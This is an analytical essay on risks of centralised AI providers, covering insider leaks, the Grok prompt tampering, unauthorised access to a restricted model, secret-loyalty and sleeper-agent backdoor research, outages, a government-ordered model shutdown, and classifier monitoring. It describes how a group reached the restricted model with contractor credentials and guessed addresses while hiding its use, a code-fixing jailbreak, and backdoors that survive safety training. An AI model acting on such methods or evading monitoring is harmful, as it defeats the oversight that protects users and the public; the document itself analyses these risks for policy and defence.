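An insider can take secrets out of the company, change how a model behaves for all its users, or use a restricted model without permission. Each has happened at least once, although none of the cases below involved stolen weights. An insider might also secretly train a model to serve one person or faction, which is more speculative but would be much harder to detect and undo.

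### Taking secrets out

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. In May 2022 he began copying confidential documents to a personal account, and he continued for about a year. In the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, prosecutors allege that Ding pasted material from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. This got past the software that Google used to catch confidential data leaving its network.

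During the same period Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), Google learned in late 2023 that he had presented his company to investors in China, and it locked him out of its network. This was about a year and a half after the first upload.

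According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, the engineer took more than 2,000 pages covering the design of Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The listed trade secrets would have helped a rival build the machinery for training a model, but they did not include model weights, so no one could have used them to run an existing model.

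Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of theft in March 2024 and later expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. A jury convicted him on all 14 in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is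 appealing his conviction.

The case is strong evidence that an employee can keep taking valuable documents out of a leading AI company for months. It is weaker evidence that an employee could take model weights, partly because weights are much larger. If each page took up 100 kilobytes, 2,000 pages would come to 200 megabytes. Under an output limit of one gigabyte an hour, transferring those pages would take 12 minutes, while transferring a terabyte of weights would take 42 days.

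Documents like those Ding took are also harder to isolate than a file of weights, because too many engineers need them every day. Ding's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, so the company had not really treated them as secrets. The jury convicted him anyway, but the figure, if roughly right, shows how widely such documents can be shared within a company.

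### Changing a model for everyone

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and one version of it replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed that version's system prompt, the instructions it receives with every request. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up the claim, which has little evidence, of "white genocide" in South Africa, even when people had asked about something else, such as why business software is hard to replace.

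VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* prints the company's explanation in full. xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes and made an "unauthorized modification" that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

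It did not name the person, explain the motive or describe how the change got past review. So the public has only the company's word that nobody in charge approved the change, and a company in this position would have good reason to blame a rogue employee even if someone senior had agreed to it. A reply that Grok generated for a user also blamed a rogue employee, but that reply is not evidence, because the model has no independent information about what happened inside the company.

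xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident that February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out. If both accounts are true, the company had about three months' warning that people could change Grok's instructions without permission, and still had not prevented it.

The attack only required editing the system prompt, which is ordinary text, whereas changing the weights would have required further training. Once an edited prompt goes live, it applies to every user's next request. For the same reason, the change is easy to reverse, and xAI did so by restoring the text.

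People noticed quickly because the new instruction was crude. Suppose instead that someone alters a prompt to make a chatbot favour one company's products in one answer in a thousand. If the chatbot gives 100 million answers a day, 100,000 of them will be biased. But a person who asks ten questions a day will see a biased answer only about once every 100 days, and will probably take it for an honest recommendation.

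### Using a restricted model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and withheld it from the public because it was so good at breaking into software. In tests, it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic gave access to 11 named partners and about 40 other organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

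Outsiders got in on the first day. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) describes them as a small group in a private channel on the chat service Discord, where members gather information about unreleased models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) explains how they reportedly did it:

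1. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and had login credentials for that work.
2. The group had details of how Anthropic named the web addresses of its models, from an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI training company.
3. They used those details to guess the address of Mythos, and the credentials let them in.

Only the contractor's employee was an insider in the strict sense, since the others had no authorised access to misuse.

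The group still had access when Bloomberg broke the story on April 21, so it could use the model for at least two weeks. Members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. They had used Mythos regularly, but not for cyberattacks or other security work, and a source close to the group said it also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. The Next Web reports that the members described themselves as curious, but according to SiliconANGLE, they avoided offensive tasks to escape detection. Someone with a worse purpose could also have avoided such tasks for two weeks and then used the model for a single attack.

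Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no sign that the activity went beyond that vendor or affected its own systems. This is limited reassurance, because someone could use a model with these abilities to attack other people's systems without breaking into Anthropic's.

David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved organisations probably had access. He has a point. If 5,000 people can use a model and each has a one in 10,000 chance of letting in an outsider during the year, the chance that at least one does is about 39%. Lindner also thought China must already have got in, but that doesn't follow. The group had help from a contractor's employee, and nobody has produced evidence that a state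 had the same help.

Employees often have more powerful access than the partners. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Mythos from February 24, six weeks before the announcement. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual safeguards, to measure what a model can do. An employee with access to one needs no jailbreak to get a dangerous answer, and outsiders may not know that the model exists.

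### A model with a secret loyalty

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a more ambitious abuse. Someone inside an AI company trains a model that appears to serve its users but secretly advances the interests of one person or a small group. Governments and armies then adopt that model, or later models that have inherited its loyalty, and the AI helps the person or group seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry particularly about the people who run AI companies, since they can direct everyone else's work.

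Delaney and colleagues list several places where a dishonest employee could attempt this during training, including the artificial text that a model learns from, the practice tasks it receives, the tests it must pass and the AI systems that score its answers. Companies increasingly use one model to help produce and check the next, so a change to one might carry over to its successors. Such a change would also be much harder to find than the change to Grok's prompt, which anyone with access could read, because nobody can identify a loyalty by looking directly at the billions of numbers that make up a model.

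Experiments have shown parts of this are possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, published in 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Training the models against examples of their own bad behaviour sometimes made them better at recognising the trigger, so they behaved well in tests but kept the hidden behaviour.

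In the 2025 experiment *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. This suggests that auditors with full access may be able to find such a secret, but that people without it would struggle. However, all four teams knew there was something to look for, which an ordinary auditor would not.

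Inserting a flaw when the prompt mentions a certain year, as models did in these experiments, is much simpler than helping to carry out a coup. A model with a useful secret loyalty would have to work out what its master wanted in unforeseen situations, hide its purpose from users and testers, and stay loyal while other staff continued to train it. The experiments did not show that a model can do all of this at once, and none of the insider cases described above involved an attempt to create such a model. The danger deserves precautions because the harm could be so large, but nobody has good grounds for putting a number on its probability.

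### How this differs from a corrupt escrow agent

A corrupt escrow agent can read other people's messages, and some of an AI provider's staff may be able to read customers' conversations. An employee who alters a model does a different kind of harm, because they can change the answers that hospital clerks, programmers and voters get from a tool they trust.

The two abuses also differ in how many people one dishonest act affects. An escrow agent still has to obtain each encrypted message and then find someone to read it. Even the insiders at Telecom Italia tapped only about 6,000 people in about ten years. An employee who changes a system prompt affects every user at once, with no further work.

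When an escrow agent secretly reads a message, the victim has almost no chance of noticing, because the message still arrives as usual. But users can see an AI model's altered answers, and thousands of them can compare notes, as they did with Grok. Restoring the prompt also stops the abuse, whereas someone who has read a stolen message still knows what it said. These advantages disappear if the change is subtle or if people have already acted on the answers.

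A software company's signing key is a better comparison than an escrow key, because misusing a signing key and altering a model both exploit users' trust in what the company sends them. The argument that central control gives insiders too much power applies well to AI, and it is probably stronger for altering a model than it was for escrow.

Customers who run downloaded weights on their own machines would avoid an overnight change like the one to Grok, but not a secret loyalty that someone trained into the weights before release.

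### Safeguards and their limits

The most direct safeguard against a rogue change is to require two people to approve it. The Clipper scheme applied the same rule to its safes. At an AI provider, the software that deploys a new prompt or starts a training run can block the change until a second person has approved that exact version. xAI had a review process in May 2025, but someone got round it. A written rule is not enough if an employee's account can still be used to skip the review.

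Suppose that one employee in 500 would abuse this power. If the company picks two approvers at random, both will be dishonest in only one pair in 250,000. Real pairs are less safe, because a dishonest employee can look for a willing partner or choose a colleague who approves everything without reading it, and a senior manager can pressure both approvers. Two-person approval works worst against company heads, whom Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about most, because they can replace an approver who says no.

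Access logs record who opened or changed what, but their main weakness is that someone has to read them and recognise a problem. Prosecutors could date Ding's first upload to May 21, 2022, so evidently some record existed, but Google does not seem to have acted until it heard about the presentation in China. Insiders can also falsify records. Prosecutors said that in December 2023 Ding had another Google employee scan his badge at a building entrance, so that he would appear to be at work in the United States while he was in China. The people using Mythos reportedly chose harmless tasks so that their activity would not stand out.

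After a theft, logs still help a company work out what the insider took and help prosecutors prove it. They may also deter people, although a sentence of just under a year may not worry someone who hopes to build a company on stolen designs.

Publishing a model's system prompt lets outsiders look for suspicious changes, but this was not normal practice in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI published its system prompts, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed nothing about those of their leading systems.

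xAI's own experience that month exposed the weakness of the idea. Grok began posting antisemitic remarks, and the company traced them to a code update that had added a set of old instructions to the prompt. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours. xAI did not blame a rogue employee this time, but the published prompts should have helped outsiders to spot the cause. They didn't, because, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found, the wording that xAI blamed did not appear anywhere in the published history. Staff were updating the public copy by hand. Willison suggests making each new prompt appear there automatically. That would prevent honest omissions, but users would still have to trust that the published text was the one in use, and it would tell them nothing about the weights.

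An outside auditor could check both. The hidden-objective experiment suggests that the auditor would need the weights and training data, not just a customer's account. An audit also describes the model only as it was on the day of the inspection, and an employee can change a prompt the next morning. The most awkward problem is that every auditor is another person with access. The credentials used to get into Mythos belonged to someone at a firm that evaluated Anthropic's models. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the provider's premises and machines, but that makes them somewhat less independent.

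Governments have begun to require reports on how companies use their own models. Delaney and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and to report on the internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to protect against insider threats. Delaney and colleagues want the reports to include how many people have each level of access, how the company vets them and how often staff break security rules.

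They recommend giving regulators the details about insiders in confidence, because a public description of a company's defences would show a dishonest employee what to avoid. That is sensible, but customers then can't judge the defences themselves and must rely on a regulator with enough time and expertise to do so.

The two state laws are also fairly weak. They require a company to describe its precautions and follow its own plan, but they set no minimum standard for the plan. They deal with catastrophic risks, so they probably wouldn't cover a change like the one to Grok in May 2025, which altered what the chatbot told the public about a political dispute.

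## What happens when a provider fails or is ordered to shut a model off?

Most outages at AI providers end within a few hours, but one caused by a government order can last much longer. In June 2026 a letter from the US Department of Commerce led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer, and most customers waited more than two weeks to get them back. A second provider or a model on the customer's own computers offers some protection if the backup doesn't fail at the same time.

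### How often the services go down

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers every incident that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI reported on their public status pages through August 2024. The median incident took roughly an hour to resolve. More than 90% ended within ten hours, but 6% to 8% lasted over a day. Many were minor faults that didn't stop the service.

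Availability is the share of time that a service works. Chu and colleagues counted a minute of partial outage as 0.3 of a minute of full outage, following OpenAI's practice. Two years later, Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gathered the companies' own published figures for the previous 90 days. In the table, an API is the connection that other companies' software uses to reach a model.

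| Service | Average availability up to August 2024 | Availability over 90 days to early September 2026 | Downtime in a year at the later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.66% | 99.64% | 32 hours |
| OpenAI's API | 99.82% | 99.94% | 5 hours |
| Claude | 99.84% | 99.4% | 53 hours |
| Anthropic's API | 99.92% | 99.5% | 44 hours |

The two sets of figures may not use quite the same method, but Anthropic's services seem to have become less reliable. User complaints also suggest a decline. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes an analysis of data from Downdetector, a website where people report faults. The analysis counted the days on which a service drew more than ten times its own median number of reports. Four large AI services had a combined six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the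 51. This measure probably exaggerates the decline, because Claude had hardly any reports in early 2025 and far more users a year later. ChatGPT's typical daily number of reports fell by almost half between April 2025 and April 2026.

The companies' own figures have weaknesses too. OpenAI cautions that its percentages combine all models, subscription tiers and types of error, so an individual customer may do better or worse. Status pages can also lag behind events. Notebookcheck found that during an outage on September 3, 2026, complaints on Downdetector rose before the official notices appeared.

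Customers rarely learn why a service failed. Only about 6% of the incident reports that Chu and colleagues studied were followed by an explanation of the cause. Research from inside the industry identifies some causes. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which covers Microsoft's services, found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents into infrastructure failures, badly configured models, faults in the software that runs the models, and operational failures.

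### Why two providers can fail together

Suppose that a hospital summarises its letters with a service that is available 99.5% of the time, the figure Anthropic reported for its API. A year has 8,760 hours, so the service is down for:

0.005 × 8,760 ≈ 44 hours a year

The hospital then signs up with a second provider that is equally reliable. If the two fail independently, the time when neither works is:

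0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 ≈ 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes a year

Now suppose that both providers rent computers from the same cloud company, and that its failures cause 0.1 of the 0.5 percentage points of downtime at each. The other 0.4 points remain independent. The time when neither works becomes:

(0.001 + 0.004 × 0.004) × 8,760 ≈ 8.9 hours a year

The shared cloud causes only a fifth of each provider's downtime, but it makes their joint downtime about 40 times as long. Engineers call it correlated failure when several things fail together because they depend on the same thing.

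Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between different providers' outages and suggested using one provider as a backup for another, but their own counts leave some room for doubt. Claude had an outage on 29 days and ChatGPT on about 11% of all days studied. Chance alone would produce about three days when both had outages, and there were seven. The numbers are small, and both companies had more incidents on weekdays, which might explain the excess. Outages on the same day may also have happened hours apart.

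The evidence that outages are correlated within a single company is much stronger. On a day when one of Anthropic's three services had an outage, each of the others had a more than 80% chance of having one too. A customer therefore gains little by using another product from the same provider as a backup.

Failures at shared clouds have since caused larger disruptions. ICTbusiness describes two in October 2025, one at Amazon's cloud business that drew about 315,000 complaints in the United States and one at Microsoft's that drew about 96,000. The failures disrupted AI services, though many of the complaints were about other websites.

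On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within a few hours. Anthropic's main incident ran from about 13:25 to 16:16 UTC. Grok's began at 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. ChatGPT's began more than an hour later, and the service recovered at 16:55. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* compared the companies' published records and found that all three were affected at once for 93 minutes. Google's Gemini was the only one of the four big services without an official outage notice.

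Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other, but nobody has established a common cause. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, blamed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic may well have been one of them. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* notes that Anthropic had arranged to rent all the computing capacity at SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre. However, Anthropic attributed its outage only to infrastructure problems, and it rents computers from several other companies.

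OpenAI blamed a "routing error". Some users suspected that people who had lost Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of events fits, but ITPro reports this explanation only as speculation. If they were right, two providers can bring each other down without sharing any equipment, because users of each turn to the other as a backup.

### One fault, every customer

A provider can also cause a correlated failure by itself, since all its customers depend on the same systems. In December 2024 OpenAI lost nearly all its services for about four hours. Willison quotes the company's explanation in *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*. Engineers had installed a new tool for monitoring their machines. A mistake in its configuration made every machine send demanding requests to the servers that coordinate them, and the larger the group, the more work each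 request took. The requests soon overwhelmed the coordinating servers in most of the large groups.

Central services can still be more reliable than the alternatives. Imagine 1,000 hospitals, each running its own AI model on a computer that works 99% of the time. Each hospital loses its model for about 88 hours a year, but on average only ten are without one at any moment. If they all move to a provider whose service works 99.5% of the time, each loses the model for only about 44 hours, but all 1,000 may lose it at the same time. The central service is better for summarising letters, which can wait. But the hospitals might prefer longer, scattered failures if they use the model to decide which emergency patients to treat first, because patients could go to another hospital nearby.

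A bad update that leaves the service running may be more dangerous than an outage. Suppose a provider updates its model and the new version sometimes leaves drug doses out of its summaries. All 1,000 hospitals would start to receive faulty summaries on the same day. They would have no reason to switch to a backup provider until somebody noticed the fault, and it would not show up in the uptime figures. Providers can limit the damage by releasing a new version to a small share of customers first. If the hospitals ran their own copies, they would install a bad version at different times, and the first to find the fault could warn the others.

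### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9, 2026. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strict limits on cybersecurity work, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer limits, to a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending software.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak for Fable 5. According to Anthropic, it essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The model identified several flaws and, for one of them, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit it. The US government learned of the researchers' report.

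At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and confirmed with a US official that the Commerce Department had sent it.

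The US order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that day. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The models came back in stages:

1. On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.
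2. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models.
3. On July 1 Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services. Customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait a little longer.

*Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this as the first time government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model. Fable 5 was off for about 18 days, or some 430 hours, which is roughly ten times the yearly downtime of a service with 99.5% availability.

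The shutdown is barely visible in the official statistics. Anthropic reported 99.4% availability for Claude over the 90 days that Notebookcheck examined, which began in early June and included the entire shutdown. For a customer who needed Fable 5 in particular, availability over the same period was about 80%.

### What each side said

The government cited national security. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the concern, and said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that their negotiations had made "significant progress" and that the company was committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments.

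There is a reasonable case for how the government acted. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public, and outsiders had got past at least one of them within three days. Officials could not know at first how much further the technique would go. It can make sense to withdraw a product before investigating when the possible harm is large and the product is easy to withdraw.

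Anthropic thought the order was a misunderstanding. It said the flaws in the report were minor and already known, and that the technique gave no access to the abilities that made Mythos 5 unusual. It tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If Anthropic was right, the order took a useful model away from customers but left attackers with the same abilities, because they could use other models.

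The company ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. But outsiders had access to the other models and could repeat the comparison, so a false claim would have been risky. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, though this is the company's summary of their view.

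Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the process to be set out in law, transparent and based on technical facts. It also warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no provider could release a new model, because nobody knows how to make one that resists every jailbreak. That argument is persuasive against a permanent ban but weaker against a short pause to find out how serious a jailbreak is.

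### The repair and the price of it

Anthropic's fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers that look dangerous. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 4.8, an older model, instead. The company said the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases.

The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's safeguards to refuse many requests that were probably innocent, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past them would unlock only harmless requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after the model returned, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted their coding more than before. Customers therefore got back a somewhat different product, and they had no way to keep the old version.

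Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion.

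Earlier testing could make another sudden shutdown less likely. If officials find a problem before release, the launch is delayed, which disrupts customers much less than losing a model they already use. But the standards Anthropic proposed are voluntary, and they don't stop the government from abruptly ordering another shutdown.

### Single point of failure and working recall

People who worry about concentration can point to how easily Fable 5 was removed. After one government department wrote to Anthropic, the company's customers everywhere, hundreds of millions by its own count, lost the model within hours. They had done nothing wrong and had no chance to appeal beforehand. Both the provider and the government with legal power over it were single points of failure.

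Defenders of central control can cite the same events. If Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 attack power stations, Anthropic could have shut it off for everyone the same day, repaired the safeguard and restored the model. No one could have done this with an open-weight model. The June case shows that a provider can carry out such a recall, but not that this one prevented any harm, because nobody has produced evidence that attackers were using the technique.

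These two descriptions concern the same switch. A provider can't build one that works only against dangerous models, because someone has to decide which models are dangerous and may be wrong. The provider can, however, make the switch more precise. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an article by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, suggests that AI companies consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans in June. But every user would have had to prove their citizenship, and a hospital in Brazil would still have lost the model.

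Everyone lost access to Mythos 5 in the recall, including organisations that had been using it to find flaws in their own software. Those outside the United States waited longest to get it back. The order also would not have stopped anyone who had already stolen the weights.

### A provider's influence as a security risk

The government objected in June that a model would do too much, and in a separate dispute with Anthropic that a model would do too little.

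The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). A January memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It cancelled its contracts with the company, began to remove Claude from its systems and barred its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor.

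At the same time, it required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that the company argued in court that this was contradictory. The requirement also suggests that a large customer can find it hard to replace a model quickly, even one it considers a security risk.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. A federal judge in California set aside one designation on August 27. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

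The law in the Washington case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that someone may sabotage an information system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to disrupt its use. The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the department had ample support for finding such a risk. It relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and on the fact that those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. It also relied on a recent disagreement between the two sides over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation already under way overseas. That disagreement left the department unsure whether the model would perform when needed.

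Regular updates to Claude added to the worry. The same court noted that the department relied on Anthropic for them when it refused in April to suspend the designation, according to the order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. A customer that relies on updates has to trust every later version of the model as well as the current one.

Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, criticised the California decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered this kind of argument at the appeals hearing in May. Dunbar said that the department could simply not buy the model if it was unsuitable, and that the government normally reserved the supply-risk label for companies from hostile countries (Bloomberg,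 *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

Dunbar's point is somewhat persuasive. A saboteur hides what they have done, whereas Anthropic had stated its two exceptions openly, and a customer can plan around a limit it knows about. It is harder to plan around a disagreement over what the limit means, especially one that arises during an operation. The department's concern about such disagreements seems justified, whatever one thinks of the label.

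The ruling lends official support to the claim that depending on a closed model is risky, but it is modest evidence. The judges considered whether the department had good enough grounds for its decision and had followed the law, and did not measure how often Claude would fail a military user. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open as of November.

If the department held a model's weights, it could decide for itself when to update the model and could train away refusals it did not want. Nobody outside the department could then use the model to enforce limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons. Whether that counts as removing a risk or creating one depends on how much one trusts the department.

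### What backups can and cannot do

An account with a second provider is the simplest precaution, and it works for most outages. If a fault affects only one company, customers can switch to the other within minutes. This would also have worked in June, because the order named two models from one company. Customers could move to a competitor or to one of Anthropic's older models.

A second provider does not always protect a customer from an outage. On September 3, a customer with accounts at OpenAI and Anthropic had no working service for much of the morning in the United States, while a customer who had paired either with Google probably still had service. Notebookcheck points out that outsiders can hardly ever tell which providers share equipment. Large customers could ask before they sign a contract, though the answer may change whenever a provider rents from a new data centre.

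Providers can also share legal risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, so a broader US government order could apply to all three at once. To protect itself, a hospital outside the United States needs a backup from another country or one it runs itself.

Switching also takes preparation. Instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another, and a hospital that has checked only whether its main model leaves out drug doses doesn't know whether the backup does too. It has to test both models and repeat the tests when either changes.

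A model on the customer's own hardware avoids most of these shared causes. It needs no provider and can work without an internet connection. It doesn't even have to be very reliable. Suppose that the hospital keeps its main service at 99.5% and adds a local computer that works only 99% of the time but fails independently. Both are down for:

0.005 × 0.01 × 8,760 ≈ 0.44 hours, or about 26 minutes a year

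This is far better than the nine hours with two providers that are more reliable but share a cloud. The two systems will not be fully independent, since a power cut at the hospital could disable both the local computer and the connection to the provider.

Small local models are now easy to run. Notebookcheck mentions one that fits on an iPhone and another, Meta's free Muse Glimmer, that needs a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Neither matches the large cloud models. Stronger open-weight models need far more equipment. Moonshot recommends 64 chips for Kimi K3, for example, and few hospitals could justify that for 44 hours of use a year. The hospital would also have to maintain the computer and install security updates itself. A government could still forbid the hospital to use a particular model, but it would have to enforce the ban against every user separately.

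How much a backup helps depends on the work. A hospital that only needs its letters summarised could switch to a much weaker model and hardly notice. But by Anthropic's account, no other model was as good as Mythos 5 at finding software flaws, so a security team that had been using it for that had to wait until the company and the government reached an agreement.

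## Does central control make monitoring and patching possible?

Central control makes monitoring and patching possible, and providers have used it to interrupt attacks and undo a bad update. Nobody knows how much misuse they miss, because most of the evidence comes from the providers and covers only what they caught. To connect a customer's requests over days or weeks, a provider must also keep conversations in a form it can read, and thieves and courts may want those records too.

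### Screening requests and answers

A provider can use classifiers, like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5 in its June 2026 repair, to check every request before the model answers it and every answer as the model writes it. If a classifier's score is too high, the provider can refuse, cut the answer short or pass the request to a weaker model. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, uses the last method. The newsletter *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) reports that cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5.

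*Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 paper by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, contains some of the most detailed published tests. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise forbidden questions, mainly about chemical weapons, and then looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole set of such questions.

| Test | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
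| Outside testers attacked a prototype | 183 people, more than 3,000 hours | Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests |
| Researchers ran automated attacks on a revised version | 10,000 prompts | 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% when the model had no classifiers |
| The public attacked a demonstration in February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

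The revised classifiers would stop most casual attempts to get past them, but somebody still beat them in a public challenge that lasted only a week. Anthropic designed all three tests, but outsiders did the attacking in two of them, which makes those results more credible than a purely internal test.

The revised version also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary customers' requests and needed about 24% more computing. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that reduced refusals to 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

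Even a small error rate produces many false alarms in a large service. Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations a day, 1,000 of them are malicious, and its classifiers catch 95% of those. If the classifiers also wrongly flag 0.38% of harmless conversations, they produce about 380,000 false alarms along with 950 correct flags, so only about one flag in 400 is correct. At an error rate of 0.05%, there are about 50,000 false alarms, and about one flag in 54 is correct. The provider can refuse all the flagged requests automatically, but its staff can't read them all, and it would be unfair to close every account that triggered a flag.

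Customers can object to a mistake only if they know about it. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic told users when it passed their cybersecurity or biology requests to a weaker model, but not when it switched models because it suspected distillation. AI researchers protested, and two days later Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

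### Linking requests and warning victims

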